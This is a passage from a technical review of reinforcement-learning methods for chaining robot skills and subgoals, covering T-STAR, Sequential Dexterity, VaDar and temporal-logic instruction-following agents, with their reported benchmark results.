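When skill i finishes successfully in state s′, it receives an extra reward proportional to Dᵢ₊₁(s′). The method is adversarial because the discriminator learns to distinguish skill i's end states from good starting states for skill i+1, while the policy learns to end in states that resemble those good starting states.

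Training has two stages. First, each skill learns separately for 20 to 25 million steps, with the parts within 2 cm and 3° of their standard positions. Its reward combines progress on the step with a bonus for behaving like the demonstrations, of which there are 200 for each part. In the second stage, the algorithm repeatedly goes through the skills in order:

1. It starts the skill from an ending of the previous skill 80% of the time, and from the standard layout otherwise so that the skill doesn't forget what it learned.
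2. If the run succeeds, it stores the first state as a good start and the last state as an ending.
3. It updates the discriminator and then the policy, including the extra reward.

The discriminator's output isn't the next skill's chance of success, but the two are related. Suppose every run of the next skill starts from a recent ending of the previous one. Let p be the chance of success from a particular ending, and p̄ the average over all endings. Good starts then contain that ending p/p̄ times as often as the endings do, and a perfectly trained discriminator outputs

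D = p / (p + p̄)

| Chance of success from this ending | Output if the average is 50% | Output if the average is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 0.67 | 0.53 |

The reward therefore favours endings from which the next skill is more likely to succeed, but it distinguishes only weakly between good endings and very good ones. The starts from the standard layout and the older stored states also distort the reward, so endings that resemble the standard layout score too high.

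### A table and a chair

Lee and colleagues tested T-STAR in simulation on assembling two pieces of IKEA furniture, each in four steps. For the table, a robot arm has to attach four legs to the top. For the chair, it attaches two supports and the front legs to the seat, and then the seat to the back. The results table below shows average progress over five training runs with 200 test episodes each, where each completed step counts as 0.25.

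| Method | Table | Chair |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only (behavioural cloning) | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Imitation only (adversarial) | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Adversarial imitation and reinforcement learning | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Hierarchical learner with skills from data (SPiRL) | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Policy sequencing | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| T-STAR | 0.90 | 0.89 |

The first five methods each completed less than one assembly step on average. Policy sequencing is the most informative comparison because it uses the same pretrained skills and the same total of 200 million training steps as T-STAR, but not the extra reward. It fully assembled 59% of tables and no chairs, while T-STAR fully assembled 87% of tables and 56% of chairs.

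On the chair, policy sequencing learned the first three steps but failed to learn the last because the third step left the parts in too many different places. Lee and colleagues plotted 300 endings of the third skill at several points in training. The endings spread out under policy sequencing as the skill learned to handle more starts, but drew closer together under T-STAR.

The chair figures are slightly inconsistent, since average progress can't exceed 0.75 if no chair is ever finished. The progress and success figures may come from different evaluations. If they describe the same trials, the failed tables under policy sequencing averaged only about 0.1 progress, so most failed on the first leg, before any handover. The runaway explanation is therefore better supported for the chair than for the table.

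The arm also returns to its initial pose after each step, so no skill starts with the arm moving or in an awkward posture. The experiment therefore tests only whether a skill leaves the parts in good places, whereas a walking robot must also finish each skill with its body in a suitable posture and motion for the next. Lee and colleagues reported each run's best checkpoint because adversarial training was unstable.

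### Moving the target inside the starting set

In skill chaining, each option's target is the next option's starting set, which changes as the agent learns. Bagaria, Senthil and colleagues (2021) found in *Robustly Learning Composable Options in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that these sets also tended to shrink, because a failure inside a set removes part of it but a success there doesn't enlarge it.

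Robust deep skill chaining trains two classifiers for each option. A permissive classifier determines where the agent can try the option, which lets the set of starting states grow, and a strict one provides the target for the preceding option. Each option also has a goal-conditioned policy, so the agent can choose a particular point in the target when it starts the option.

They tried two rules for choosing this point. The simpler rule picks a state from which the next option has already succeeded. In an open arena, it sometimes chose points beyond the final goal, and the simulated ant overshot. The second rule works backwards from the final goal, adding the value of reaching each candidate to the value of continuing from there. It chose points on the way to the goal and earned more reward.

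If ten options in a chain each succeed 95% of the time, the agent gets through all ten without a failure only about 60% of the time. Each of the changes made the chains more reliable in a U-shaped ant maze. Across three mazes, the new method easily outperformed the original deep skill chaining, which had some success only in the U-shaped maze.

Serris and colleagues object that the policy inside each option is still myopic. Even if the agent chooses a better point as the goal, the policy earns the same reward for every state that satisfies that goal. Bagaria and colleagues similarly say that all states in the target as a whole are equally rewarding for the option.

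The objection is stronger here than for Pinball because the classifiers in the ant tasks use only the ant's position. With classifiers like these, the method would reward the car in the hallway equally for reaching the chosen point with any heading. The experiments don't show how much this matters, since they all use the ant, and its posture rarely matters. The chain also leads to a single final goal, so a new destination would need a new chain.

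### Predicting how well the next skill will do

The configuration at each handover between skills matters much more for a robot hand. In *Sequential Dexterity*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a hand with 16 joints to build with toy blocks in four steps: find the right block in a box, turn it, grasp it and insert it. If the hand grasps the block with its studs facing sideways, the grasp succeeds but the block becomes difficult to insert.

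They first train the skills in order, starting each one from the successful endings of the one before. Then they train a transition feasibility function, F, which predicts the total reward the next skill will earn from a given ending. Its input is the last ten observations instead of only the final one, because an object's velocity can decide whether the next skill succeeds. Finally, they go backwards through the skills, retraining each with the reward

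λ₁ × (its own reward) + λ₂ × F

After retraining a skill, Chen and colleagues fit a new F for it and use that to retrain the skill before it. They argue that this lets the last step influence all the earlier ones, whereas T-STAR connects only neighbouring skills. After retraining, the hand favoured grasps with the studs facing up, while T-STAR's discriminator accepted many with the studs facing sideways.

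The table shows success rates in simulation, including those for a second task in which the hand picks up a tool and turns it into position for use.

| Method | Blocks | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Policy sequencing | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| T-STAR | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| Next skill's own value function | 0.08 | – |
| Feasibility function, final observation only | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| Feasibility function, last ten observations | 0.46 | 0.60 |

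T-STAR's large gains over policy sequencing don't carry over to every robot. Its advantage was 28 and 56 percentage points on the furniture but is only 3 and 5 points here.

The value function did poorly even though DCIL's chaining bonus also comes from a critic. A critic is reliable only for states like those it has learned from, and DCIL keeps training its critic on the states the agent actually arrives in.

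The robot also uses the feasibility function at run time to choose which skill to run. It checks the skills from last to first and runs the first one whose predicted reward passes a threshold, so it can repeat a failed step or skip one that is already complete. Allowing three such switches raised success by more than 30%, which may account for part of the gap in simulation. On a real robot, where every method could switch up to ten times, the new method placed one type of block in 12 of 20 trials, compared with 3 of 15 for T-STAR. It stacked two blocks in 5 of 15 trials, compared with 0 of 13 for T-STAR.

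### Newer rewards for the handover

In *SCaR*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2024) criticise T-STAR for only drawing the endings of each skill towards the starts of the next. They add a second discriminator that also draws the starts of each skill towards the endings of the previous one, and they adjust the balance between imitation and reinforcement learning during training. They report better results than earlier skill-chaining methods on eight simulated tasks and one simple real-world task. Their criticism is somewhat overstated, since T-STAR already starts most of its second-stage runs from the previous skill's endings.

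The closest recent successor, *Foresight Residual RL for Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation with Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), estimates success directly instead of using resemblance. It starts from a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The method leaves this model unchanged and trains a small policy for each step to correct its actions. In the simulated task, the robot grasps a wrench, fits it onto a nut and turns it. A loose grasp or a shallow fit counts as success for its own step but can cause failure later.

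The method scores each ending of a step by restarting the next skill from it several times and counting the successes. A network then learns to predict the chance of success from an image of the ending, and this prediction replaces the usual reward of 1 for completing the step. Training runs from the last step to the first, so the skills that follow a step are already fixed when its endings are scored.

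Multiplying the reward by the chance that the next skill succeeds has a stronger effect than adding that chance as a bonus. Suppose a quick grasp gives the next skill a 30% chance of success and a slower one gives it 90%. With multiplication and a discount factor of 0.99, the robot would take up to 109 extra time steps to get the better grasp. If the reward were 1 plus the chance of success, the robot would take at most 37. Multiplication also gives no reward for an ending from which the next skill always fails, whereas the robot would still receive 1 with an added bonus.

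The robot completed the whole task in 85.6% of trials, compared with 54.5% when every successful ending earned the same reward. The success rates of the individual steps, tested separately, hardly changed, which is unusually direct evidence that the gain came from how the steps ended.

Liu and colleagues argue that T-STAR, SCaR and the feasibility function all optimise a proxy, the overlap between the states where one skill ends and those where the next begins. This is a fair description of the discriminators in T-STAR and SCaR, although their output can still reflect the chance of success. It fits the feasibility function poorly, since that already predicts how much reward the next skill will earn.

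The new method is still short-sighted because it predicts only one step ahead. A grasp that allows the wrench to fit but slips during turning can still receive full reward. The method also has to restart the next skill repeatedly from the same state, which is easy in a simulator but hard with a real wrench and nut.

### Connecting skills without retraining them

Other recent methods leave the skills unchanged and add a movement between them. *AtomBridge* (2026) describes a "skill-chaining gap" between the states where a fixed model ends one task and the states where its demonstrations of the next task begin. The method searches for movements that bring the robot to a suitable position before it touches the next object. *SkillWeave* (2026) also inserts a bridging motion between two policies, which avoids the extra reinforcement learning that T-STAR and feasibility functions require.

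This works well if the problem is the arm's position. T-STAR's return to the initial pose is a simple version of it. But Lee and colleagues point out that a transition between fixed skills can fail when something outside the robot has to change. Moving the arm to a better position won't fix a part that was inserted too shallowly or bring back one that has rolled away.

Larger models haven't removed the original problem. *Long-VLA* (2025) reports that a vision-language-action model did worse on a task when other tasks came before it than when the model started the same task from a familiar state. Widening each skill's starting set also remains a concern. *BOSS* (2025), a benchmark for long robot tasks, warns that this can greatly increase the number of states to cover.

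A single policy can get past the first part of a furniture assembly, contrary to what the earlier furniture experiments suggested. *FurnitureVLA* (2026) uses one model to assemble several pieces of furniture with two arms in simulation. Dividing the assembly into subtasks still helped. The model did better than one trained with a single instruction for the whole job, especially on furniture with large, heavy parts.

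*AlphaNIST* (2026) goes further and trains one policy, rather than separate skills, to assemble up to ten pairs of parts in no fixed order. The policy receives a single reward when every pair is together. It can leave one pair unfinished while it works on another, and it changes its approach to a pair depending on the parts nearby. So far it has worked only in simulation and has not been tested on a physical assembly board.

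## Kitchen tasks: one policy trained on the value of every remaining subgoal

A single policy that carries out a whole task has no handovers between separately trained skills, but it can still be short-sighted if it is trained only on its current subgoal. In *VaDar*, Saxena, Goel and colleagues give two examples from simulated kitchens. In ArrangeTea, a robot arm has to put a kettle on a tray, put a mug beside it and close the cabinet that held the mug. The short-sighted policy puts the kettle where it leaves no room for the mug, so the arm knocks the kettle off the counter when it brings the mug. In PreSoakPan, the arm has to put a pan in the sink, put a sponge in the pan and turn on the water. The short-sighted policy drops the pan in a position where the sponge can't rest on it.

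In both cases the robot completes its subgoal. The simulator checks only that the kettle is on the tray or the pan is inside the basin, so the goal does not specify the exact placement.

The harm also comes late, because the robot has to lift the sponge between placing the pan and placing the sponge, and it can lift the sponge even if it has placed the pan badly. An agent such as GCP-2, which prepares for only two goals at a time, would therefore have no reason to avoid either mistake with these lists of subgoals.

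Saxena and colleagues' method, Value Disaggregation (VaDar), trains the policy on the values of later subgoals as well as the current one. The policy never receives a subgoal as input.

### One value for each subgoal

PreSoakPan has five subgoals:

1. Lift the pan.
2. Put the pan in the sink.
3. Lift the sponge.
4. Put the sponge on the pan in the sink.
5. Turn on the water and move the gripper away.

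During training, the simulator checks all five subgoals after every step. A completed subgoal stays complete for the rest of the episode. Each subgoal has its own reward of −1 per step until the robot completes it, and a small positive number, such as 5, per step afterward.

The critic, Q(s, a, g), estimates a separate return for each subgoal g. For a stored step from s to s′, training pulls the estimate for every subgoal towards

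min(r(g) + γQ(s′, a′, g), cap)

where r(g) is the reward for subgoal g and a′ is the policy's action in s′. A step in which the arm reaches for the pan therefore also updates the estimated value of turning on the water. In the usual subgoal-conditioned method, that step would update only the value of lifting the pan.

The cap is necessary because a completed subgoal keeps earning reward at every step. With a reward of 5 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, its value would grow to 500. With a cap of 15, which Saxena and colleagues use in one experiment, the value soon reaches 15 and stays there whatever the robot does next. The critic can then keep training on completed subgoals without their values becoming disproportionately large.

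The policy learns to choose actions with a high weighted sum of these values:

Σ w(g) Q(s, a, g)

Each weight is 0 or 1, depending on which subgoals the robot has completed. The weights and subgoals are used only in training, so the finished policy needs only the state as input. The state is enough because the subgoals never change and the state usually shows how far the robot has got. For example, if the pan is in the sink and the sponge is on the counter, the robot deals with the sponge next. The racing drone Swift needed only one gate in its input for a similar reason.

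### Four weightings

Suppose the robot has completed the first two subgoals of PreSoakPan. The current subgoal is to lift the sponge, and the next is to put it on the pan. The table gives the weights under each of the four schemes that Saxena and colleagues define.

| Weighting | Lift pan | Pan in sink | Lift sponge | Sponge on pan | Water on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current-myopic | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
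| Current-future | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Next-myopic | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Next-future | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

When only the last subgoal remains, all four schemes give it a weight of 1 and the rest 0.

The policy chooses where to put the pan one stage earlier, while the robot is still carrying it. At that point, current-myopic counts only getting the pan into the sink, and next-myopic counts only lifting the sponge. Unlike these two, both future-aware schemes count putting the sponge on the pan, so they penalise a bad placement.

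A simplified version of the kettle example shows how the sum changes the robot's choice. Suppose the robot can put the kettle down carelessly after 20 steps or carefully after 25. If it is careless, the mug never fits; otherwise, the mug is on the tray 100 steps later. The table uses a discount factor of 0.99 and a cap of 15, and leaves out the other subgoals.

| Placement | Value for kettle | Value for mug | Sum |
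|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | −5 | −100 | −105 |
| Careful | −10 | −67 | −77 |

The careful placement is better for both objects together, although the careless one is better for the kettle alone. The −100 is the value of losing 1 point per step indefinitely.

If both values count, the careful placement is worthwhile only if it takes at most 31 extra steps, the same limit as for a car with these distances and this discount factor. Next-future allows more extra steps because a quick placement earns nothing in itself. The robot still has a reason to finish the current subgoal, since it must do so before it can complete the later ones. The extra steps are still limited because taking longer over the kettle delays lifting the mug, which does count.

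Saxena and colleagues recommend next-future as the default. They found that current-future can learn slightly faster at first if the pretrained policy rarely reaches the first subgoal, but is more likely to favour the current subgoal over later ones.

### Subgoals that can be done in either order

Some tasks have no single current subgoal. In Transport, from the Robomimic benchmark, one robot arm removes a lid, grasps an object and lifts it, while a second arm picks up a piece of rubbish and drops it in a bin. The first arm can hand over the object only after both have finished, and the second arm then puts it in its target bin.

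These subgoals have a partial order, in which some must come before others but the rest can happen in any order. According to *Total-Order and Partial-Order Planning*, Sacerdoti introduced partial orders to planning in 1975 so that a planner wouldn't commit too early to one sequence.

In VaDar, every incomplete subgoal whose prerequisites are complete counts as current. At the start of Transport, these are removing the lid and grasping the rubbish. The next subgoals are the ones that directly follow them, namely grasping the object and dropping the rubbish in the bin. Next-future gives a weight of 1 to these two and to everything that depends on them:

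- lifting the object
- handing it over
- placing it in the target bin

The same policy can therefore learn to move both arms at once. A policy that receives one subgoal at a time would have to work on one arm's task before the other's, even though neither task depends on the other yet.

Transport is the only task in the experiments with a partial order, and Saxena and colleagues don't compare it with a version whose subgoals form a single sequence. The results therefore show that the method works with a partial order, but not how much that order contributes.

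### Where it helped and where it made little difference

In the main experiments, every method started from a policy pretrained to imitate demonstrations. Saxena and colleagues stopped this pretraining early, while success was still low, and let each method learn by trial and error for the same number of steps.

They combined VaDar with three learning algorithms, OGPO, FQL and Soft Actor-Critic (SAC). OGPO and FQL train policies that can represent several ways of doing the same thing. *OGPO* (2026) describes a policy that turns random noise into an action over several steps, with the critic's value as the reward at the end. They also used SAC to train the car in the hallway.

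The main comparison was with two short-sighted methods that train on the current subgoal alone. One gives the subgoal to both the policy and the critic, and the other gives it only to the critic. The table summarises the results.

| Benchmark | Algorithm | VaDar compared with the short-sighted methods |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa365, three kitchen tasks | OGPO | Better |
| Robomimic, Transport and Tool-Hang | OGPO | About the same |
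| Robomimic, Transport and Tool-Hang | FQL | Faster learning |
| LIBERO, three kitchen tasks | SAC | Better |
| OGBench, one drawer task | SAC | About the same |

The largest gains were on RoboCasa365. On LoadDishwasher, where the robot puts a cup and a bowl in the rack and closes the door, only VaDar reached a high, stable success rate. On PreSoakPan, its success rate was nearly double that of the best alternative. On ArrangeTea, it outperformed the other methods and trained more steadily.

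Task length doesn't fully explain the pattern. Episodes last up to 1,200 steps in the RoboCasa365 tasks and up to 1,000 in Tool-Hang, where the robot inserts a frame into a stand and hangs a wrench on it. Yet VaDar had no clear advantage on Tool-Hang with OGPO. In the OGBench task, the robot presses a button, opens a drawer, puts a block inside and closes it. There are few ways to press a button or open a drawer that would make the next subgoal harder, which may be why the short-sighted methods did as well as VaDar.

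Saxena and colleagues describe VaDar as the first algorithm to solve difficult long tasks in RoboCasa365. Elsewhere they claim, more narrowly, that it is the first method to go from imitation to reinforcement learning and converge on these tasks without a vision-language-action model as its policy, and that it does so from fixed initial conditions.

Large models already had some success on the same tasks. *RoboCasa365* (Nasiriany, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2026) reports that after further training on demonstrations, one such model, GR00T N1.5, succeeded in 70% of trials on PreSoakPan and 47% on each of the other two tasks. *ZimaBlue* (2026) reports 78% on PreSoakPan and 54% on LoadDishwasher. These models worked from camera images in varied kitchens, whereas VaDar received the simulator's exact state in a fixed one, so the results aren't directly comparable.

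Hindsight relabelling did badly in this setting. On a LIBERO task in which the robot puts a mug in a microwave and closes the door, a SAC agent with relabelling barely improved on its initial imitation, even when it received information about the subgoals. Almost any position an agent reaches by accident in a maze is a useful goal to practise, but most accidental arrangements of a mug and a microwave probably teach the robot much less about the task.

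### Separating the critic from the weighting

VaDar changes both how the critic learns and what the policy maximises. Saxena and colleagues tested these changes separately. The table summarises the main variants on the RoboCasa365 tasks. PreSoakPan was the only task used to test the variants whose policy receives the subgoal and whose critic trains on all subgoals.

| Subgoals the critic trains on | Values the policy maximises | Policy receives the subgoal? | Result |
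|---|---|---|---|
| Current | Current | Yes | Baseline |
| All | Current | Yes | Close to baseline |
| All | Current | No | No better than baseline |
| All | Later ones included | Yes | Close to VaDar |
| All | Later ones included | No | VaDar |

Training the critic on all subgoals isn't enough if the policy's short-sighted objective leaves out most of what the critic has learned. On PreSoakPan, that objective accounts for most of the baseline's weakness, since adding later subgoals to it closes most of the gap even if the policy still receives the current subgoal as input. Removing the subgoal from the input improves performance little, and its main advantage is that nothing has to identify the current subgoal while the robot works.

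On Tool-Hang with FQL, the short-sighted method did learn more smoothly and finish with a higher success rate when only its critic, not its policy, received the subgoal. Saxena and colleagues suspect that a policy with subgoal inputs has trouble when one subgoal changes to the next.

Another experiment shows that the critic's training matters too. It compared two agents whose policies maximised only the value of the last subgoal. One had a critic trained on every subgoal, while the other was an ordinary agent whose critic trained only on final success. The policies' shared objective wasn't short-sighted, because a badly placed pan lowers the chance of final success. The agent whose critic trained on every subgoal did much better on the RoboCasa365 tasks, and on several it came close to the full method.

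These results make sense if an agent needs both an objective that includes later subgoals and a critic that can estimate their values. The short-sighted agent's values are easier to estimate, but its objective leaves out later subgoals. The ordinary agent's objective includes them, but its critic learns too little from a reward that comes only at the end.

The benefit of intermediate values depends on the learning algorithm. Using only the final value often worked nearly as well with OGPO, but next-future weighting improved results further with FQL.

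Saxena and colleagues suggest that the critic benefits because all its estimates come from one network. A state far from the end of the task may be close to an intermediate subgoal, and learning to predict success at that subgoal could teach the network features that also help it predict final success. This is a hypothesis, and they did not examine what the network learned internally.

### Why not simply add up the rewards?

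A simpler agent could add the subgoal rewards together and train an ordinary critic on the total. For fixed weights and perfectly accurate values, this would give the same result:

Σ w(g) Q(s, a, g) = the value of the summed reward Σ w(g) r(g)

The two sides are equal because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. In practice, the version with summed rewards failed to learn the harder RoboCasa365 tasks and learned more slowly elsewhere. This suggests that estimating each value separately makes learning easier, as also seemed to be the case in *Locally-Guided Actor-Critic*. However, VaDar's weights change during an episode and its values are capped, so the equation doesn't hold exactly and the comparison isn't perfectly controlled.

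Saxena and colleagues also tried learning a more detailed reward for each subgoal from comparisons between better and worse attempts. A critic trained on the weighted sum of these rewards did worse than VaDar on all four tasks they tested. On PreSoakPan, it learned faster at first but levelled off at a lower success rate.

### Choosing actions for a frozen policy

In all these experiments, the policy changes along with the critic and so collects different experience. To test the critic more directly, Saxena and colleagues froze a policy trained only to imitate demonstrations. At each decision, the policy proposed several sequences of eight actions, and the robot carried out the one the critic gave the highest value.

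The experiment compared a VaDar critic with a sparse-reward critic, which learned only from final success. Both critics trained on the same demonstrations and on attempts by the same frozen policy. The table gives average success rates in per cent after 280,000 steps, with three training runs per critic and 96 test episodes per run.

| Task | No critic | Sparse, 4 options | VaDar, 4 options | Sparse, 64 options | VaDar, 64 options |
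|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArrangeTea | 23 | 23 | 55 | 2 | 22 |
| PreSoakPan | 22 | 28 | 28 | 25 | 36 |
| Tool-Hang | 32 | 44 | 77 | 32 | 40 |

With four options, the VaDar critic more than doubled success on ArrangeTea and Tool-Hang. The sparse-reward critic didn't improve success on ArrangeTea and improved it less than VaDar on Tool-Hang. On PreSoakPan, the two critics did equally well with four options.

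Choosing among more options usually made results worse. A larger set is more likely to contain an unusual action whose value the critic greatly overestimates. The VaDar critic also needed enough training. After only 40,000 training steps, choosing among four options on Tool-Hang gave 25% success with the VaDar critic and 42% with the sparse-reward critic.

At one step just before the robot inserted the frame in Tool-Hang, the sparse-reward critic gave nearly the same value to all 64 candidate actions. The VaDar critic's values varied about ten times as much, and the highest were for actions close to those that led to success.

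Saxena and colleagues interpret these results as evidence of a better critic, but some of the gain may come from a difference in what the two scores measured. The VaDar score was the next-future sum, which includes intermediate subgoals, while the other critic's score covered only final success. Using only the VaDar critic's value for the last subgoal would have separated the two effects. The reported test also required the simulator to report completed subgoals while the robot was working, which the policies in the main experiments didn't need.

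A short-sighted critic can also be good at choosing among a fixed policy's actions. In September 2026, a month before VaDar appeared, *SeeQ* (Singh, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested one on real two-armed robots. The critic first outputs the current subtask as text, then estimates an action's value for that subtask alone, with a training target that stops at the subtask's end. Using it to choose among eight actions proposed by a vision-language-action model raised average success on four tasks, including hanging up a shirt and packing groceries, from 35.4% to 66.7%.

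Singh and colleagues also trained critics on the success of the whole task. The robot hung up the shirt in 10 of 24 trials without a critic, 12 with a whole-task critic of the same general type as SeeQ, and 22 with SeeQ. They acknowledge that their critic favours local progress. For example, a robot could knock over one item while packing another, which would make the remaining subtasks harder without lowering the value of the current one. They suggest adding an estimate of later consequences, which is close to what VaDar does.

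SeeQ's short-sightedness probably does less harm because its critic only chooses among actions proposed by a model that learned largely from people completing the whole task. Many of those actions may already suit the next subgoal. In VaDar's kitchen tasks, the critic instead changes the policy throughout training, so a short-sighted objective can move the policy further and further from the demonstrations.

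### One kitchen and a fixed list

VaDar depends on a fixed set of subgoals for each task, so it wouldn't work for the car in the hallway, whose destination varies and isn't part of the state. Saxena and colleagues leave larger or continuous sets of goals, such as goals given as images or text, to future work.

The training signal also depends on checking whether each subgoal has been reached. In the main experiments, the simulator did this using exact information about the objects. For PreSoakPan, Saxena and colleagues instead had a vision-language model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, judge the intermediate subgoals from camera images. The robot learned somewhat more slowly at first but reached a similar final success rate. The policy and critic still received the exact state, and the simulator still reported whether the whole task had succeeded.

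All the experiments were in simulation and began with imitation. For the RoboCasa365 tasks, the initial policy learned from about 150 demonstrations produced by a vision-language-action model, so the robot didn't have to learn the tasks from scratch.

RoboCasa365 normally changes the kitchen's layout and fixtures each time an episode starts. Saxena and colleagues kept both the same because the state didn't contain enough information about the surroundings for a policy to handle such changes. The robot's base also stayed in one place. A policy could therefore do well on ArrangeTea by learning one good spot for the kettle in this kitchen, without learning to judge how much room a mug would need on a different tray.

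## Instructions in temporal logic: the whole sequence or one subgoal at a time

VaDar learns one fixed list of subgoals for each task. Other researchers train a single agent to follow instructions it has never received before, such as "reach blue, then green, and never touch red". These instructions already list the later subgoals, so a designer can easily include them in the policy's input, but researchers disagree about whether doing so helps.

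### From an instruction to a list of subgoals

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for describing what should happen over time. It combines simple statements, such as "the robot is in a blue zone", using "and" (∧), "not" (¬) and operators such as F (eventually), G (always) and U (until). The example becomes

F(blue ∧ F green) ∧ G ¬red

The agent uses a labelling function to determine which statements are true in each state. Most methods assume that this function is known. Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues (2026) instead trained a network to infer the labels from raw observations and rewards in *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization*. Their agent did about as well as one given the true labels.

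Standard algorithms convert the formula into an automaton, a small set of states that tracks progress. The example needs three states, plus one for failure.

| Automaton state | What the agent must reach | What it must avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for blue | Blue | Red |
| Waiting for green | Green | Red |
| Done | Nothing | Red |

The first two rows are the agent's subgoals. The automaton state records how far the agent has got through the instruction, much like the index in DCIL-II. If an instruction contains "or", the automaton has several paths to completion and the agent has to choose one. Many of these methods use Büchi automata, which can also represent instructions that never end, such as visiting blue and green repeatedly.

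"Blue" is only a partial description of a state. It doesn't specify the robot's speed or heading, or even which blue zone the robot is in.

### Two blue zones

Suppose a map has two blue zones and one green zone. The nearer blue zone is 10 steps from the robot and 30 steps from green. The farther one is 14 steps from the robot but only 12 from green. The table gives the value of each route at a discount factor of 0.98.

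| Route | Total steps | Value of reaching blue | Value of completing the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the nearer blue zone | 40 | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| Through the farther blue zone | 26 | 0.75 | 0.59 |

An agent that considers only "reach blue" chooses the nearer zone and takes 14 extra steps. If that zone is in a room whose door locks behind the agent, the agent never reaches green.

*LTL2Action* (Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues, 2021) tested policies on a map with locking doors. Two rooms each contain a blue square, but one also contains a red square and the other a green one. The instruction is equally likely to be "blue, then red" or "blue, then green". A policy given only "blue" has no information about which room to enter, and it succeeded in half of the tasks. A policy given the whole instruction earned the maximum reward.

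A time limit, like a locked door, can turn a short-sighted choice of subgoal into one that keeps the agent from finishing the task. In an example from *Generalizing LTL Instructions via Future Dependent Options* (Xu and Fekri, 2022), an agent has to collect wood, a diamond and an axe, in that order. Taking the nearer wood makes the whole trip longer, so the agent can't finish within the limit of 12 moves.

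### Policies that receive the rest of the instruction

LTL2Action rewrites the instruction as the agent makes progress, so "blue, then green" becomes "green" once the agent reaches blue. The policy receives an encoding of the remaining instruction. The agent gets a reward of 1 for completing the instruction and −1 for violating it.

Vaezipoor and colleagues also introduced two test environments that later papers adopted. LetterWorld is a 7-by-7 grid in which each of 12 letters appears twice. In ZoneEnv, a simulated robot steers and accelerates across a walled plane with eight randomly placed coloured circles, two of each colour. The agent therefore often has to choose between two matching targets, as with the two blue zones.

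The LTL2Action paper compares its agent in LetterWorld with a myopic agent that is told only which letters would make immediate progress or break the instruction. When there was nothing to avoid, both agents completed essentially every instruction. But the LTL2Action agent's average discounted return was 0.47, compared with 0.40 for the myopic agent, so the myopic agent generally took longer.

When there were letters to avoid, LTL2Action also had a higher average reward before discounting (0.98 compared with 0.88). On instructions with sequences up to twice as long as in training, the figures were 0.98 and 0.71. Vaezipoor and colleagues had thought it reasonable to expect a myopic policy to generalise better, because it has less to learn, but they didn't observe this.

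Xu and Fekri instead train an option for each subgoal that also receives the list of subgoals still to come. When the option reaches its subgoal in state s′, its learning target is

r + γV(s′, remaining subgoals)

The second term serves the same purpose as DCIL's chaining bonus but works for any sequence. In three environments, options trained the same way but without later subgoals learned quickly at first but ended with the worst overall performance of the methods tested. *Generalization of Temporal Logic Tasks via Future Dependent Options* (Xu and Fekri, 2024), a later version, adds a planner that chooses the best remaining sequence each time an option finishes.

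*DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) searches the automaton for every path that completes the instruction and turns each path into a sequence of things to reach and avoid. The policy and its value function both take a sequence as input, and the agent follows the sequence with the highest value. During training, the agent receives a reward of 1 only when it finishes the whole sequence, so it gets nothing for reaching the early subgoals on a dead-end route. In the grid, by contrast, intermediate rewards could lead an agent into a dead end. Because the full-sequence reward is hard to find at first, training starts with single subgoals and gradually moves to longer sequences.

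GCRL-LTL, a 2023 method by Qiu and colleagues, plans a route through the automaton but gives the policy one subgoal at a time. Averaged over six instructions in ZoneEnv, DeepLTL succeeded in 93% of trials and took 227 steps, while GCRL-LTL succeeded in 87% and took 347.

In LetterWorld, DeepLTL also handled sequences much longer than the three subgoals it had trained on. It reached 12 letters in order in 98% of trials, compared with 93% for GCRL-LTL. With six letters to reach and another to avoid at each stage, DeepLTL succeeded in 95% of trials and GCRL-LTL in 62%.

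The gap was much wider in a ZoneEnv layout where the robot could go to either a green or a yellow zone but had to avoid blue on the way. Yellow was the safer choice. DeepLTL succeeded in 79.6% of trials and GCRL-LTL in 9.2%, because GCRL-LTL's planner did not account for the blue zones when it chose green. A better planner could correct this while still giving the policy only one subgoal at a time.

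### The case for one subgoal at a time

*One Subgoal at a Time* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2025) argues that a policy given whole sequences will struggle with unfamiliar ones. Twelve letters allow only 12 single subgoals, but if letters can repeat, they allow 1,728 sequences of three and about 9 trillion sequences of twelve, so an agent can practise only a tiny fraction of the long sequences. If its input contains only the current subgoal, a longer instruction gives it nothing unfamiliar to interpret. Dietterich made a similar argument for subtasks that ignore their context.

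Later subgoals are also less useful if the agent can't yet see where they are. When Guo and colleagues limited the agent's view to half the environment, their method, GenZ-LTL, outperformed DeepLTL.

GenZ-LTL also differs from DeepLTL in making avoidance a hard constraint. DeepLTL subtracts 1 from the reward for a violation, so the agent can accept some risk to finish faster. In GenZ-LTL, a second value function estimates the worst violation ahead, and training prioritizes preventing it over reaching the subgoal quickly.

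GenZ-LTL also simplifies what the robot observes. ZoneEnv normally provides a separate set of distance readings for each colour. GenZ-LTL combines them into one set for the zones to reach and another for the zones to avoid, so the policy doesn't need colour information. It could therefore handle colours it had never trained on, and succeeded in 93% of trials in a version of ZoneEnv with ten colours.

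GenZ-LTL's agent sees only its current subgoal, but its training objective may also cover later ones. In training, when the agent reaches a subgoal, the episode continues with a new one chosen at random. The published algorithm adds up rewards to the end of the trajectory, which appears to include those for later subgoals. If so, the agent has a reason to arrive in a generally useful state, like the walkers on random stepping stones, but it can't prepare for the particular colour that comes next.

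### Success rates and path lengths

Guo and colleagues tested the agents in ZoneEnv on four instructions from the DeepLTL paper and four longer ones with more to avoid. The table gives averages, and the step counts include only successful trials.

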